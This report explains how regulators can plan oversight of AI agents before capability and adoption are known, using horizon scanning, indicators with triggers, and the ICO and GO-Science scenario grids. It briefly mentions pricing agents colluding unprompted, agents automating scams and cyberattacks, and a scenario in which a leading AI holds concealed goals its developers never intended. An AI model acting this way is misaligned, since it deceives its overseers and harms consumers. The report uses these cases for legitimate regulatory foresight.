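# Planning regulation of AI agents before their capabilities and uptake are known

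## The regulator's problem: deciding before the facts are in

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out steps towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, an email account or a means of payment, with limited supervision. By late 2026 large technology companies were selling agents to the public. Regulators have to start deciding how to oversee agents before anyone knows how capable they will become or how widely people will use them. Planning this early means preparing for several possible futures and deciding in advance which developments would call for action.

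### What an agent does that a chatbot does not

A chatbot answers questions and leaves any action to the user, while an agent can also act for the user. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, sells agents under the name Dots. Its December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a user who bought a television a few weeks ago from a shop that has since cut the price by $300. A chatbot could explain how price matching works if the user thought to ask. The Dot detects the price cut unprompted, checks the shop's policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. Dots can also make purchases, which subscribers in the United States approve through a ChatGPT Wallet, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide*.

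In *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), which brings together Britain's data protection, competition, financial and communications regulators, distinguished agents by their loop of planning and acting. An agent breaks a goal into smaller tasks, uses other software to carry them out, and adjusts as results come in. Looking things up online does not make a system an agent, since many chatbots do that.

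The DRCF also described five levels of autonomy. A "tool" does only what the user asks at that moment. An "assistant" plans a few steps but leaves the user to carry them out, while an "operator" completes a defined task, such as an expense claim, from start to finish once someone authorises it. A "collaborator" starts and coordinates work without constant prompting and needs approval only for major decisions. The highest level, an "autonomous actor", manages resources and improves itself with little human help. In March 2026 the DRCF placed most working systems at the assistant and operator levels and called the collaborator mostly theoretical. Eight months later OpenAI was selling Dots, which it advertised as assistants that take on ongoing responsibilities and "find ways to help before you ask". That description is close to the DRCF's collaborator, although an advertisement is weak evidence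 of how well a product works.

### Two unknowns: capability and adoption

Capability is how long, varied and loosely specified a task agents can complete, and how reliably they complete it. Adoption is how widely people use agents and how much access and authority they give them. A regulator needs to know about both, because a weak agent with millions of users can cause different kinds of harm from a strong agent with a few users.

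Even a weak agent can cause large losses if enough people use it. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suppliers for the drinks that staff wanted, but it also sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. An improved version at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* lost over $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation 5. One vending machine doesn't need a regulator. But if five million households used an equally gullible agent for their shopping, and sellers learned how to talk it into bad deals, a loss of $20 per household (an invented figure) would total $100 million, and no household would lose enough to make a complaint worthwhile.

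*From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a study of British AI regulation, noted that agents could already automate certain scam calls and some components of cyberattacks. If a stronger agent could run a whole attack, ten criminals with access to it could do serious damage without showing up in any survey of usage. A regulator would need capability tests to spot that risk, and user numbers to spot the five million households, whose agent is mediocre and may never get any better.

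Some harms can arise simply because many agents interact. The DRCF warned that pricing agents may learn to coordinate without being told to, and that such problems can arise across a network in which each agent looks harmless.

Capability and uptake influence each other (people are slow to trust an unreliable agent with their money), but they need not move together. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, cites a survey of AI researchers. The median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires employers to put the machines to work. The wording of such questions can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years, so the exact gap of 69 years is unreliable, but the answers do suggest that the researchers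 expect use to trail ability by a long way.

In late 2026, AI agents are strongest at work whose result a computer can check. Leading models can complete tasks that take a human about a working week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), which reports on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Agents do worse at work that calls for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). METR researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure, which is a problem for regulation that relies on measuring them.

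AI agents have quickly become more widely available. OpenAI launched its Dots agents in late September 2026, and at first individuals could get one only on a plan starting at $100. Nine weeks later the company extended them to its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, presented the move as a contest with Meta's rival agent. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes agents in general as rapidly becoming more powerful and more common, with safety practices that are still immature. It is harder to establish how many people use agents and what they let the agents do.

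### Risk, uncertainty and deep uncertainty

In everyday speech and most writing about AI, a risk is a chance of harm. Decision theorists also use the word more narrowly, for a situation where people know the possible outcomes and the probability of each. For example, a car insurer cannot tell which drivers will crash next year but has a good idea how many will. Decision theorists call a situation uncertain when people may be able to list the outcomes but have no reliable probabilities for them.

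Deep uncertainty is worse still. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), an earlier RAND study, uses the term for cases where analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, at least one of three things: the model that links the main driving forces to the future, the probabilities to put into that model, or how to value different outcomes.

Agents meet all three conditions. On the model, the DRCF thinks agents could concentrate markets in a few hands or open new markets, and it does not claim to know which. Even specialists struggle to estimate the probabilities. Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster at METR, published predictions for 2026 in mid-January. By early March, Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, judged the ones about software engineering "much too conservative". On values, a competition regulator may welcome a shopping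 agent that reads its user's whole purchase history to find bargains, while a data protection regulator may not, even if they agree on every fact.

Lempert and his co-authors concluded that planners should look for *robust* policies, which do reasonably well compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures, because a policy optimised for analysts' best guess may fail if that guess is wrong. Robust policies are often adaptive, meaning that they change as information comes in. Popper, Lempert and Bankes (2005), in *Shaping the Future*, gave the example of a climate policy that ensures emissions fall but has a safety valve to stop the cuts from becoming too expensive.

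A robust policy, one that works tolerably in every scenario, may not be the best choice for any of them, and if the probabilities were available it would be wasteful to ignore them. Sarma and colleagues accept that some inputs to AI forecasts, such as trends in computing power, are informative. They still advise planners to treat forecasts the way military planners treat contingencies, preparing for those that are plausible and serious without waiting for everyone to agree on the odds.

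### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) gives the classic argument against waiting until the uncertainty clears. Early in a technology's life, a government could still steer it, but too little is known about its harms to justify the attempt. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, 2018, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

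*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, explains both halves of the problem. Regulators learn a technology's effects late because those effects depend on what firms build with it and how people adjust their behaviour around it, neither of which has happened at the start. Control becomes harder because the technology gains supporters with an interest in keeping it as it is. This could happen with Meta's agent, Muse, which is free and which Meta plans to pay for by taking a cut of transactions, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026). A rule against such commissions today would disrupt a business plan. In six years, if shops and payment firms have built their businesses around the commissions, the same rule would meet organised opposition.

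Acting early also carries risks, as the European Union has found. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, before agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act rests on a tacit assumption that an AI system has clear boundaries when it goes on the market and fairly stable risks afterwards, and that this assumption fits agents badly because they act and adapt on their own. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the modern version of the regulator's problem the "evidence dilemma" and warns that acting too early can entrench measures that do not work. This usefully extends Collingridge's argument, because rules gain defenders just as technologies do.

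Scholars disagree about how severe the dilemma is. The UCLA article concludes that the tension is real but that the record of recent decades refutes the bleakest version of it. Strong control can make up for poor knowledge, as in civil aviation, where a limited number of competent organisations run the system under strict supervision. A new technology may also cause harm through a familiar mechanism. By that reasoning, regulators can address agents that pay fraudsters without waiting to learn how fraud works. The article is more pessimistic about two categories that both seem to apply to agents: harms that depend on how people respond to a technology, and "weakly defined" technologies, among which it lists AI.

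The DRCF's members agree that existing British law on data protection, consumer rights, competition and finance already applies to agents. *Architecture Without an Architect* (2026), a discussion of global AI governance, also expresses doubt that AI requires a complete overhaul of regulation, because it mostly speeds up and transforms activities that existing jurisdictions cover. If that is right, much of the early work is finding the gaps in current rules.

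Some of the critics whom Genus and Stirling review find the dilemma's split between "early" and "late" too crude, since developers and users go on shaping a technology in the middle of its life. Genus and Stirling complain that people cite the dilemma far more often than they engage with the rest of Collingridge's book. Collingridge did not consider the dilemma insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) also notes. His main remedy was to make decisions that are easy to correct, rather than to predict better. This meant keeping several options open, avoiding large fixed costs and shortening the time it takes to discover and undo a mistake. A study of the future that leaves the regulator no better able to act therefore deals with only half of the dilemma, and Collingridge would probably have considered it the less important half.

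### The vocabulary and the order of work

*Foresight* is the organised study of possible futures to inform present decisions. Unlike forecasting, it does not have to identify which future is most likely.

Suppose a financial regulator worries about agents that buy things their users never wanted, so it tracks disputed purchases per 100,000 agent transactions. That rate is an *indicator*, a quantity or event that someone watches to tell which future is approaching. The regulator picks a rate of 40 as its *threshold*, the value at which something is to happen. The threshold obliges nobody to act until the regulator ties it to a named action, a responsible body and a deadline, which makes it a *trigger*. For example, if the rate passes 40, the regulator's payments division publishes draft refund rules within 90 days. Many proposals lack some of these parts. For instance, Sarma and colleagues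 suggest that planners should revise their assumptions once AI systems can complete multi-week software projects on their own. Their wording includes a threshold and an action, but no deadline or responsible body.

*Response time* runs from the first measurable sign to the moment firms obey the new rule. It takes in the months spent noticing, arguing, drafting and consulting, plus any grace period. Say the rate of disputed purchases doubles every six months and the response time, counted from the day the rate reaches 40, is eighteen months. The rate will double three times before the rule bites, and reach 320. So a regulator that finds 320 intolerable has to move at 40. As a formula, for an indicator that doubles at a steady pace:

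threshold = intolerable level ÷ 2^(response time ÷ doubling time)

In practice, regulators can take much longer than eighteen months to respond. The AI Act took forty months from proposal to entry into force, and the EU has since postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. Dots, by contrast, moved from an expensive plan to a cheaper one in nine weeks.

The planning itself consists of five tasks:

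1. **Scan** for early signs of developments that may matter later. Foresight practitioners call this horizon scanning.
2. **Build scenarios**, which are descriptions of possible futures, from the two unknowns of capability and adoption. The British data protection regulator, the ICO, published four of them for agents, looking two to five years ahead.
3. **Test the regulatory options** against every scenario, to find out which rules hold up and which work in only one future.
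4. **Choose indicators** of capability and adoption that would show which scenario is approaching.
5. **Set triggers**, with enough lead to cover the response time.

Testing comes before measurement because data on agents is expensive to collect and companies hold much of it. The tests show which facts would change the regulator's choice of rule and are therefore worth collecting.

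## Horizon scanning: finding and sorting early signs

Horizon scanning, the first of the five planning tasks, starts with early signs that practitioners call *signals*. A signal might be a product launch, a research result or a cluster of odd complaints, and many come to nothing. *The Futures Toolkit* (Government Office for Science, 2024) gives British officials a five-step method: recruit scanners, identify sources, gather and store the signals, analyse them, and write up the results. The method suits any policy team, so a regulator has to add parts covering its own legal powers and who will act on the findings.

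### Setting the scope and time horizon

The team agrees on a scoping question before collecting anything. The Government Office for Science gives the example of choosing whether to study the future of the car, of transport or of mobility. A team that looks only at cars is likely to miss wider changes in how people get around. For a financial regulator interested in agents, "Which chatbots will be able to pay for things?" is also too narrow, while "What will AI do to finance?" is so broad that nearly every article about AI would count as a signal. "How might people hand financial decisions to software by 2031?" is manageable and would also cover an automatic savings tool that nobody markets as an agent.

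The Government Office for Science suggests looking ten, twenty or more years ahead. The ICO looks two to seven years ahead in its recent scans, which makes more sense for a technology that changes as fast as agents do. But the horizon shouldn't be shorter than the regulator's response time. If a new rule takes four years and the scan covers two, the regulator will only find developments that arrive before it can make rules for them.

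### Collecting signals

The Government Office for Science recommends starting with no more than ten scanners from a range of backgrounds. Each writes about one page a week on a signal, explaining what it is, how it relates to the policy area and why it seems important. Ten people will produce 60 pages in six weeks. They should read outside the organisation's usual range, including trade journals, foreign newspapers, academic papers and researchers' social media accounts, and can also interview experts. For its *Horizon Scan 2024*, POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, consulted experts at over 60 universities and similar institutions. The DRCF opened a mailbox, announced in *Joining up on future technologies* (2021), where anyone could report a new technology at any time.

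Reading other organisations' scans saves time, but the results will be out of date, which is a serious drawback with agents. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions, publishes an annual scan called TechSonar. *TechSonar Report 2025* (2024) covered six trends, all of them in AI, but did not include agents. They appeared a year later, in *TechSonar Report 2025-2026* (2025).

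The Government Office for Science also advises counting how many signals fall into each of six categories: political, economic, social, technological, legal and environmental. A scan about agents will tend to collect mostly technological signals, because developers announce new capabilities. Signs of adoption get less publicity. For example, an insurer might exclude purchases by agents from its cover, or customers might start telling a bank's complaints team that their AI assistant bought something.

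### Removing duplicates and hype

When in doubt, scanners should include a signal, so someone has to clean up the list afterwards. The most useful habit is to trace every item to its original source. Six articles about the same product launch count as one signal, even if they appeared in six countries.

Tracing also exposes weak evidence. Biometric Update's *UK ICO launches report, unveils plans to foster responsible agentic AI* cites a survey of large American firms by the news company PYMNTS. The share of technology chiefs who refused to give agents meaningful autonomy fell from 98.3% in August 2025 to 63.3% in November. That could be an important sign of adoption, but a drop of 35 percentage points in three months is so large that a scanner should check whether PYMNTS asked the same question of similar firms both times before recording it as fact.

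It helps to label each signal as announced, on sale, or measured in use. Announcements can stay in the database as long as nobody later mistakes them for evidence of use.

### Scoring the signals

On the official form for logging a signal, *Horizon Scanning* (2024), scanners score the potential scale of impact and the certainty of the outcome from 1 to 5, and record when the impact would come. In the workshop that follows, however, the Government Office for Science has them plot impact against *likelihood*. Likelihood differs from certainty because a development that almost certainly won't happen has a low likelihood but a high certainty.

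Certainty is the better score for agents. Under deep uncertainty a likelihood of 2 out of 5 is a guess, and it can push an important signal down the list just because nobody knows much about it. A second exercise in the same toolkit, called driver mapping, avoids this by sorting developments on importance and certainty, with a different next step for each combination:

- **Important and fairly certain:** act now.
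- **Important but uncertain:** research it further, or use it to build scenarios.
- **Less important and uncertain:** keep track of it.
- **Less important and fairly certain:** set it aside for the moment.

Suppose a financial regulator gives "agents can make payments" 5 for importance and 4 for certainty. It should start work on that now. "Customers' agents haggle with firms' agents" might get 5 and 2, so the regulator should explore it in scenarios. "Small AI models run on a phone without an internet connection" might get 2 and 2, so the regulator should look at it again next year.

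A regulator also needs to score how far each signal falls within its powers. The EDPS does something similar by giving each technology a privacy risk ratio, based on European guidelines for assessing data protection risks. If a high-impact signal falls outside the regulator's powers, the next step is to tell another regulator or the government. Agents that make payments are a borderline case. According to the DRCF, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) already has rules for agents that form part of a regulated financial service, while a retailer's shopping assistant may need FCA authorisation, depending on what it does. I expect a signal about such agents to get a middling score for powers, and the reason for that score would be more useful than the number.

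### Owners and next steps

The official form has a space for the person who submitted the signal, but not for who must deal with it or what should happen next. Users can adapt the form, and a regulator should add an owner, a next step and a review date, because otherwise signals may be recorded and sorted but not acted on.

For the final report, the Government Office for Science suggests choosing four to eight developments and checking whether existing policy already takes account of each. It says that planning in advance how the organisation will use the findings is key. Its toolkit gives the example of the Food Standards Agency, which regulates food safety. The agency invited 300 people to take part in a Delphi exercise, in which experts answer several rounds of questionnaires anonymously, about how the British food system might change over ten years. It made modest but concrete use of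 the results, which shaped its research programme for the next two years.

### How four programmes compare

The ICO, the FCA, the DRCF and the EDPS have published scans that cover agents. The FCA's *Emerging Technology Horizon Scan 2026* (2026), released in June, was its first public scan.

| Programme | Method | Output | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICO | Scans broadly, then studies the most complex and risky technologies in depth | Tech Horizons reports on four to eight technologies each; longer Tech Futures reports on one field | Monitoring of agents through 2026; a statutory code on AI and automated decisions |
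| FCA | Research, foresight analysis and talks with experts | Three scenarios looking towards 2030 | The scan names no owners or next steps |
| DRCF | Desk research, a public call for views, and workshops with staff of all four regulators | Papers on single topics, such as agents | A list of what each regulator plans to do |
| EDPS | Staff nominate technologies, a task force picks six, and colleagues review each chapter twice | An annual report | Publicity and awareness-raising |

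The ICO's two series serve different purposes. Tech Horizons is broad and fairly shallow. Its three editions, in 2022, 2024 and 2025, covered sixteen topics, from drones to digital diagnostics. None was explicitly about agents, though "personalised AI" in 2024 came close. The ICO published a Tech Futures report on agents in January 2026, which contains its four scenarios. According to WiredGov's *New ICO ‘Tech Futures’ report on agentic AI* (2026), the ICO looked for data protection risks specific to agents, beyond those already known from generative AI. This is a good filter because it keeps a regulator from treating known problems as new ones.

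The FCA uses "scenario" more loosely. Its three scenarios are AI that manages people's money, crime that uses convincing fakes, and financial products that run on shared digital ledgers. All three could happen at once, so they are closer to themes than to alternative futures. A regulator could not use them to test whether a rule that works in one future would fail in another. They are better suited to the FCA's stated purpose of informing debate.

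The DRCF's shared team exists because one agent can fall under several regulators. In its example, a retailer's assistant recommends products, reads customers' purchase histories, offers store credit and searches other websites. The assistant could fall under data protection, consumer, financial and online safety law, and regulators scanning separately might each have found only the issues in their own area.

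The EDPS is the most open about its method, although only its own staff take part. In November 2025 it forecast that specialised agents for particular industries would come before agents with broad abilities, but ten months later OpenAI launched Dots, a general assistant for the public.

### Following one signal: agents that can pay

In Britain, the DRCF called for views on agents in autumn 2025. In January 2026, the ICO said developers were building agents for uses that included transactions.

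The DRCF explained in March that this might need a regulator's attention because of the "bundling" of actions. An agent might collect personal data from several sources, choose a product, accept the terms, start the payment and pass data on to the seller's partners in rapid succession, and its user would not experience these as separate decisions. Much of consumer protection assumes a moment when the customer sees the price and terms and decides, but the user of such an agent may never have that moment. One remedy the DRCF proposed was clear thresholds for when an agent must ask for human approval.

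In June the FCA set out how people might come to delegate more to agents. At first an agent compares products and fills in forms. Later it recommends actions, and its user mostly clicks through. In the last stage, "do-it-for-me", it negotiates and pays within agreed limits and sends an occasional summary. The FCA also warned that people might approve an agent's requests as casually as they now accept cookies on websites. That would be a problem for the DRCF's remedy, because asking for approval more often could make each approval less meaningful.

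In March, the FCA had no specific requirements for AI agents, and its existing rules applied to them, including the Consumer Duty, which requires financial firms to deliver good outcomes for their customers. Relying on existing rules is also a decision, and may well be the right one. The FCA could reconsider it after the Mills Review, which covered how AI could reshape retail finance from 2030 and was due to make recommendations to the FCA's board in the summer of 2026.

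The signal was noticed, explained and given a possible route to a new decision within about nine months, but the public scans did not turn it into a task. A full entry would have named a team, a deadline and a question to answer, such as whether a customer has authorised a payment if the agent stayed within the agreed limit but the customer never saw the price.

### How scans go wrong

**Relying on sellers.** When the FCA described agentic payment systems as "increasingly evident", it linked to a payments company's blog post about a Mastercard product. The post is decent evidence that the product exists, but it doesn't show that many people use it. The same problem is part of the EDPS's method, because one of its two main indicators is projected market growth. For agents, it cites a forecast that sales will rise from $3.6 billion in 2024 to nearly $171 billion in 2034, or 47.2% a year. Such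 forecasts reflect investors' enthusiasm as well as the technology's prospects, so a scan that uses them to select topics will tend to pick those people are already excited about.

The easiest way to detect this failure is to count how many links lead to someone with something to sell. Another useful check is whether bad news is included, and the FCA does well on this. It warned that public debate about AI often goes further than the evidence supports, and noted that the payments company Klarna had stepped back from parts of its AI customer service.

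**Following fashion.** The DRCF held symposiums on the metaverse, Web3 and quantum technologies in 2022/23 (DRCF, *Horizon Scanning*, 2023). The first two were then at or near the height of their fame. The ICO also chose immersive technologies and decentralised finance for its 2022 report. The regulators may still have chosen well, because a fashionable technology can also be important, and the early attention would have been useful if people had moved into virtual worlds as predicted. But when several regulators choose the same subject at the same time, they have probably all been reading the same news. The EDPS, ICO, DRCF and FCA published their work on agents within eight months of each other, and by then businesses were already using some agents.

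A regulator can test whether its scans follow fashion by going back to old ones and checking what became of each topic. The Regulatory Horizons Council, which advises the British government on regulating new technology, has done part of this. According to the OECD's Observatory of Public Sector Innovation, the council evaluated its first two rounds of reports through interviews and a team review, then began setting up a way to monitor what happened to its recommendations.

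The DRCF says its paper on agents does not indicate any regulator's current or future policy, and the FCA says its scan is neither a prediction nor guidance. Such disclaimers are useful because they let officials speculate more freely and keep firms from mistaking a scenario for a rule. But they also let a regulator publish a warning and then do nothing about it, without having to explain why.

### What Parliament found in 2014

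The British government launched a new horizon scanning programme in the Cabinet Office in July 2013. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee found "substantial weaknesses" in it, as reported in UK Parliament's *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014). The programme's new bodies consisted entirely of civil servants, and it had no web page of its own. The committee blamed poor planning and a lack of clear ministerial oversight.

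The government disputed part of this. In its reply, printed in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014), it cited a two-day symposium with over 200 delegates from government, industry and universities. As an example of follow-up, it said that a scan on resource nationalism, where countries restrict access to their raw materials, had led to a group of senior officials who would take the scan's recommendations forward. However, Chambers (2014) reports in *Select committee attacks ‘flawed’ horizon-scanning programme* that a spokesperson admitted the Cabinet Office had not published as quickly as it would have liked.

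The committee thought the work of Foresight, an older programme in the Government Office for Science, was excellent, but noted its "relative lack of impact on policy". It blamed the office's location in the business department and wanted to move it to the Cabinet Office. The government saw no compelling reason to do so, and merged the two scanning teams instead. I am not convinced that location was the main problem. The merged team had a central position and access to the most senior civil servants, but it no longer exists. Other officials have taken over the work.

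The committee also asked for regular reviews of scanning in every department. The government declined, preferring to step in when it identified a problem. This is a weak answer, since scans typically fail by missing something, and without a review nobody may notice what was missed until harm occurs.

Jonathan Cowie, a former head of science policy at the Institute of Biology, had suggested a simpler remedy to the inquiry, which was to require the relevant department to say what it thought of a scan's findings (Research Professional News, *Elite academies demand government response to their reports*, 2013). A regulator could adopt this rule for itself. Within, say, 60 days of each scan, the owner of each signal would publish a short reply saying that the regulator is acting on it, is watching it and will review it on a stated date, or is dropping it for the reasons given.

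## Building a scenario matrix of capability and adoption

Horizon scanning leaves a regulator with some developments that are important but too uncertain to act on. Scenarios are a way to think these through. The most common method is the scenario matrix. Planners pick two uncertain variables, take a high and a low value of each, and describe the future in each of the four cells. Pierre Wack created the method at the oil company Shell in the 1970s, according to Bishop, Hines and Collins in *The Current State of Scenario Development* (2007). They consider it a very good technique but observe that consultants have made it the default for all their scenario work.

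The ICO used a matrix for its January 2026 report on AI agents and explained its method in enough detail for other regulators to copy most of it.

### How the ICO chose its two axes

The ICO's *Annex I* describes role play at two internal workshops, where participants played people with a stake in agents and made up events along an imagined timeline. They used a version of Futurecast, an exercise from the United Nations' Global Pulse programme. The ICO ran the exercise twice with different people to see which themes came up both times, and found that control, transparency and economic effects did. Repeating the exercise guards against the quirks of one group, but two groups from the same organisation may have the same blind spots.

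After some desk research, staff interviewed academics, interest groups and companies about the best and worst outcomes, information rights and how the market might develop. Staff used the answers to check their own conclusions.

The ICO then compiled a long list of at least 26 variables. Eleven described aspects of capability, such as autonomy and security. Eight were social or political, such as public trust and liability rules, and the rest concerned adoption, the market and the ways people use agents. Staff ranked the variables by impact, uncertainty and relevance to the ICO's remit, and workshop participants agreed on a shortlist of three: adoption, capability and market diversity.

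The ICO formed three pairs from three variables and sketched four scenarios for each pair. It showed the scenarios to colleagues and used them to frame questions for outsiders. It then compared the quality of the insights each set produced, and chose capability and adoption. It does not explain why it rejected market diversity, which makes this decisive choice the hardest to check. Trial grids are still worth copying, because a few rough paragraphs can expose a useless axis before anyone has written a full report around it.

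Staff filled in the final four cells by answering the same twelve questions about each. These included what the main companies were doing, how harms would arise, whether the public used agents, and what complaints the ICO would get. The last question is especially useful because the answer describes the regulator's future workload.

### Tests for a good axis

The ICO looked for variables that were uncertain, significant and independent of each other.

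Each axis should be uncertain, meaning that both of its ends are plausible. "Whether agents can use a web browser" fails this test because they already can. The axis should also have a large effect on what the regulator must do. Nobody knows which programming language agent developers will prefer in 2030, but the answer would rarely change a data protection rule.

Independence matters because correlated axes waste cells. Suppose each variable is equally likely to end up high or low, and the correlation between them is ρ. Then:

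chance of each matching cell (both high, or both low) = (1 + ρ) ÷ 4

chance of each mismatched cell (one high, one low) = (1 − ρ) ÷ 4

If high and low are equally likely for both capability and adoption, and the two are uncorrelated, each cell has a 25% chance. At a correlation of 0.8, the matching cells (both high or both low) have a 45% chance each and the mismatched cells 5% each. At a correlation of 1, the mismatched cells are impossible, which leaves planners with two futures instead of four. Under deep uncertainty nobody knows the correlation, so planners can test the matrix by trying to write a believable paragraph about how each mismatched cell might come about.

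As a fourth test, regulators should check that the variable is largely outside their control. The ICO's long list included liability mechanisms and levels of AI governance, which governments partly decide. A regulator that uses its own rules as an axis can't use the scenarios to find out whether those rules work.

### The ICO's four futures

In the ICO's *Scenarios for the future of agentic AI*, low-capability agents are not much more sophisticated than the chatbots of early 2026. They stick to particular tasks and sometimes fail unpredictably. High-capability agents solve harder problems in more settings with less supervision. Some can edit their own code, but they are not superintelligent. Under low adoption, people use agents for a few tasks or in a few sectors, while under high adoption they use them nearly everywhere, often inside other software.

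| Scenario | Capability | Adoption | Main source of harm | ICO's likely workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarce, simple agents | Low | Low | People give weak agents unsuitable tasks | A manageable number of complaints and data breaches |
| Just good enough to be everywhere | Low | High | Frequent errors and careless deployment | Heavy demand for intervention, in increasingly familiar cases |
| Agents in waiting | High | Low | People misuse agents that work well | Few cases, each complex and different |
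| Ubiquitous agents | High | High | Agents work as intended but invade privacy | Constant and highly complex |

In the "Scarce, simple agents" scenario, the technology has not lived up to its marketing. People check agents' work and give them few tools, and most deployments are isolated, so failures don't spread far. The ICO's concerns are much the same as with generative AI. A few high-profile failures still occur, some because employees use agents without permission. Investment falls, which makes agents more expensive for ordinary people and further discourages their use.

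In the "Just good enough to be everywhere" scenario, shops, banks and government services adopt agents despite their mistakes, because of aggressive marketing or because customers don't know about the flaws. Agents make up facts about people, send personal information to the wrong recipients and create security holes. Correcting agents becomes a normal part of work, and some companies sell "agents" that are really low-paid humans. The earlier example of a gullible shopping agent used by five million households would fit this scenario.

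In the "Agents in waiting" scenario, agents have become much more capable, but high costs, public distrust or a lack of liability rules limit their use. Because most users are skilled specialists, the ICO expects less trouble from inaccurate data and more from intrusion and people losing control of their information. Each system is custom-built, so an investigator would learn little from earlier cases.

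The most worrying feature of the "Ubiquitous agents" scenario is that agents can cause harm even when they work as intended. Anyone can tell an agent to gather information about a person from many sources, and shopping agents exchange personal data when they negotiate with retailers' sales agents. Agents still make mistakes, but these are hard to spot among so much activity.

The grid separates capability from adoption, which a regulator could easily confuse. Adoption mostly determines how many cases the ICO gets, while capability mostly determines how difficult they are and whether the harm comes from agents failing or succeeding. A regulator that planned only for "more AI" might therefore hire the wrong people. In "Just good enough to be everywhere", the ICO would need many caseworkers with standard procedures, while in "Agents in waiting" it would need a few investigators who can analyse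 an unfamiliar system.

### The Government Office for Science's longer method

The Government Office for Science (GO-Science) also builds scenarios for AI, but keeps more of the variables. It developed its *AI 2030 Scenarios Report* in 2023 and published it in April 2025 to help officials design policies that are resilient to risks. The report covered what the most advanced models can do, who owns them, how safe they are, how people use them and the geopolitical context.

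GO-Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes how the team produced that first set. The team defined two extremes for each of the five uncertainties, giving 32 (2⁵) possible combinations. It then checked each extreme against those of the other uncertainties to find pairs that made no sense. This is a form of *morphological analysis*, a method for working out which values of several variables can occur together. It is efficient because five uncertainties have only 40 pairs of extremes to check, and ruling out one pair removes eight of the 32 combinations, since the other three uncertainties can still take either value. Thirteen combinations remained, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

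For the June 2026 update, GO-Science made the effect on jobs a separate uncertainty, because it had previously combined how widely people use AI with whether AI replaces workers. It also scored each scenario from 1 to 5 on all six uncertainties. A high access score means many companies and countries can compete and powerful models are affordable.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
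|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The extra axes show how different two futures can be even when AI is equally capable in both. In both Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, AI can do most of the work of a person with a remote job. In Augmented Growth, several American companies lead the market, humans stay involved in most tasks and unemployment is stable. In Transformation Economy, most users rely on two American companies, most office work is done without human involvement, and unemployment reaches recession levels. Both would probably count as "Ubiquitous agents" on the ICO's grid.

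The scores look more precise than they are. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 profiles, too many to check for coherence. GO-Science instead rewrote its earlier scenarios with new evidence, replaced one, and adjusted the scores by judgement. Open Frontier's capability score fell from 3 to 1 because the team decided the scenario should represent a slowdown. Slow Burn has two scores for access, a 3 in the main text and a 2 in an annex.

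The scenarios also assume that the British government does not intervene, so that officials can test their policies against them. The ICO, by contrast, lists a lack of governance or liability frameworks as a possible cause of its "Agents in waiting" scenario. A regulator testing a new liability rule in that scenario would have to consider that the rule itself might increase adoption.

### "Capability" is several things

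The ICO's capability axis combines autonomy, reliability, range of tasks, complexity of goals, the ability to handle vague instructions, and other factors. The ICO accepts that these may not improve together, and gives the example of agents that become much faster but no more reliable. It still considers a combined variable sufficient for its purposes. Combining the factors also keeps the work manageable, because giving autonomy and reliability separate axes alongside adoption would require eight scenarios.

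But the bundle leaves out a kind of agent that regulators should worry about, one that can work alone for a week but makes a serious mistake in one job out of fifty. It doesn't fit at the low end because it is far more capable than a chatbot, or at the high end because the ICO's high-capability agents are more reliable than today's. The harm would come from errors, as in "Just good enough to be everywhere", but each error could be larger and take longer to find.

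Agents could realistically become able to attempt much longer tasks while remaining too unreliable for some everyday ones. GO-Science cites METR's figures for the length of software task that leading models can complete about half the time, which rose from around four minutes in March 2024 to twelve hours in February 2026. That is rapid progress, but a success rate of one in two would be far too low for paying bills.

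The bundle also includes control. The ICO assumes that people in its high-capability futures have made some progress in managing agents, because that work is under way and organisations want reliable technology. This is one of its weaker arguments, since organisations also want secure software and criminals still break into it. GO-Science scores capability and security separately. In its Take-Off scenario, the leading AI system outperforms experts at nearly everything but has concealed goals that its developers never intended. The ICO's grid has no scenario with powerful agents under poor control. A regulator could fix this without adding an axis by writing two versions of each high-capability scenario, one with good control and one without.

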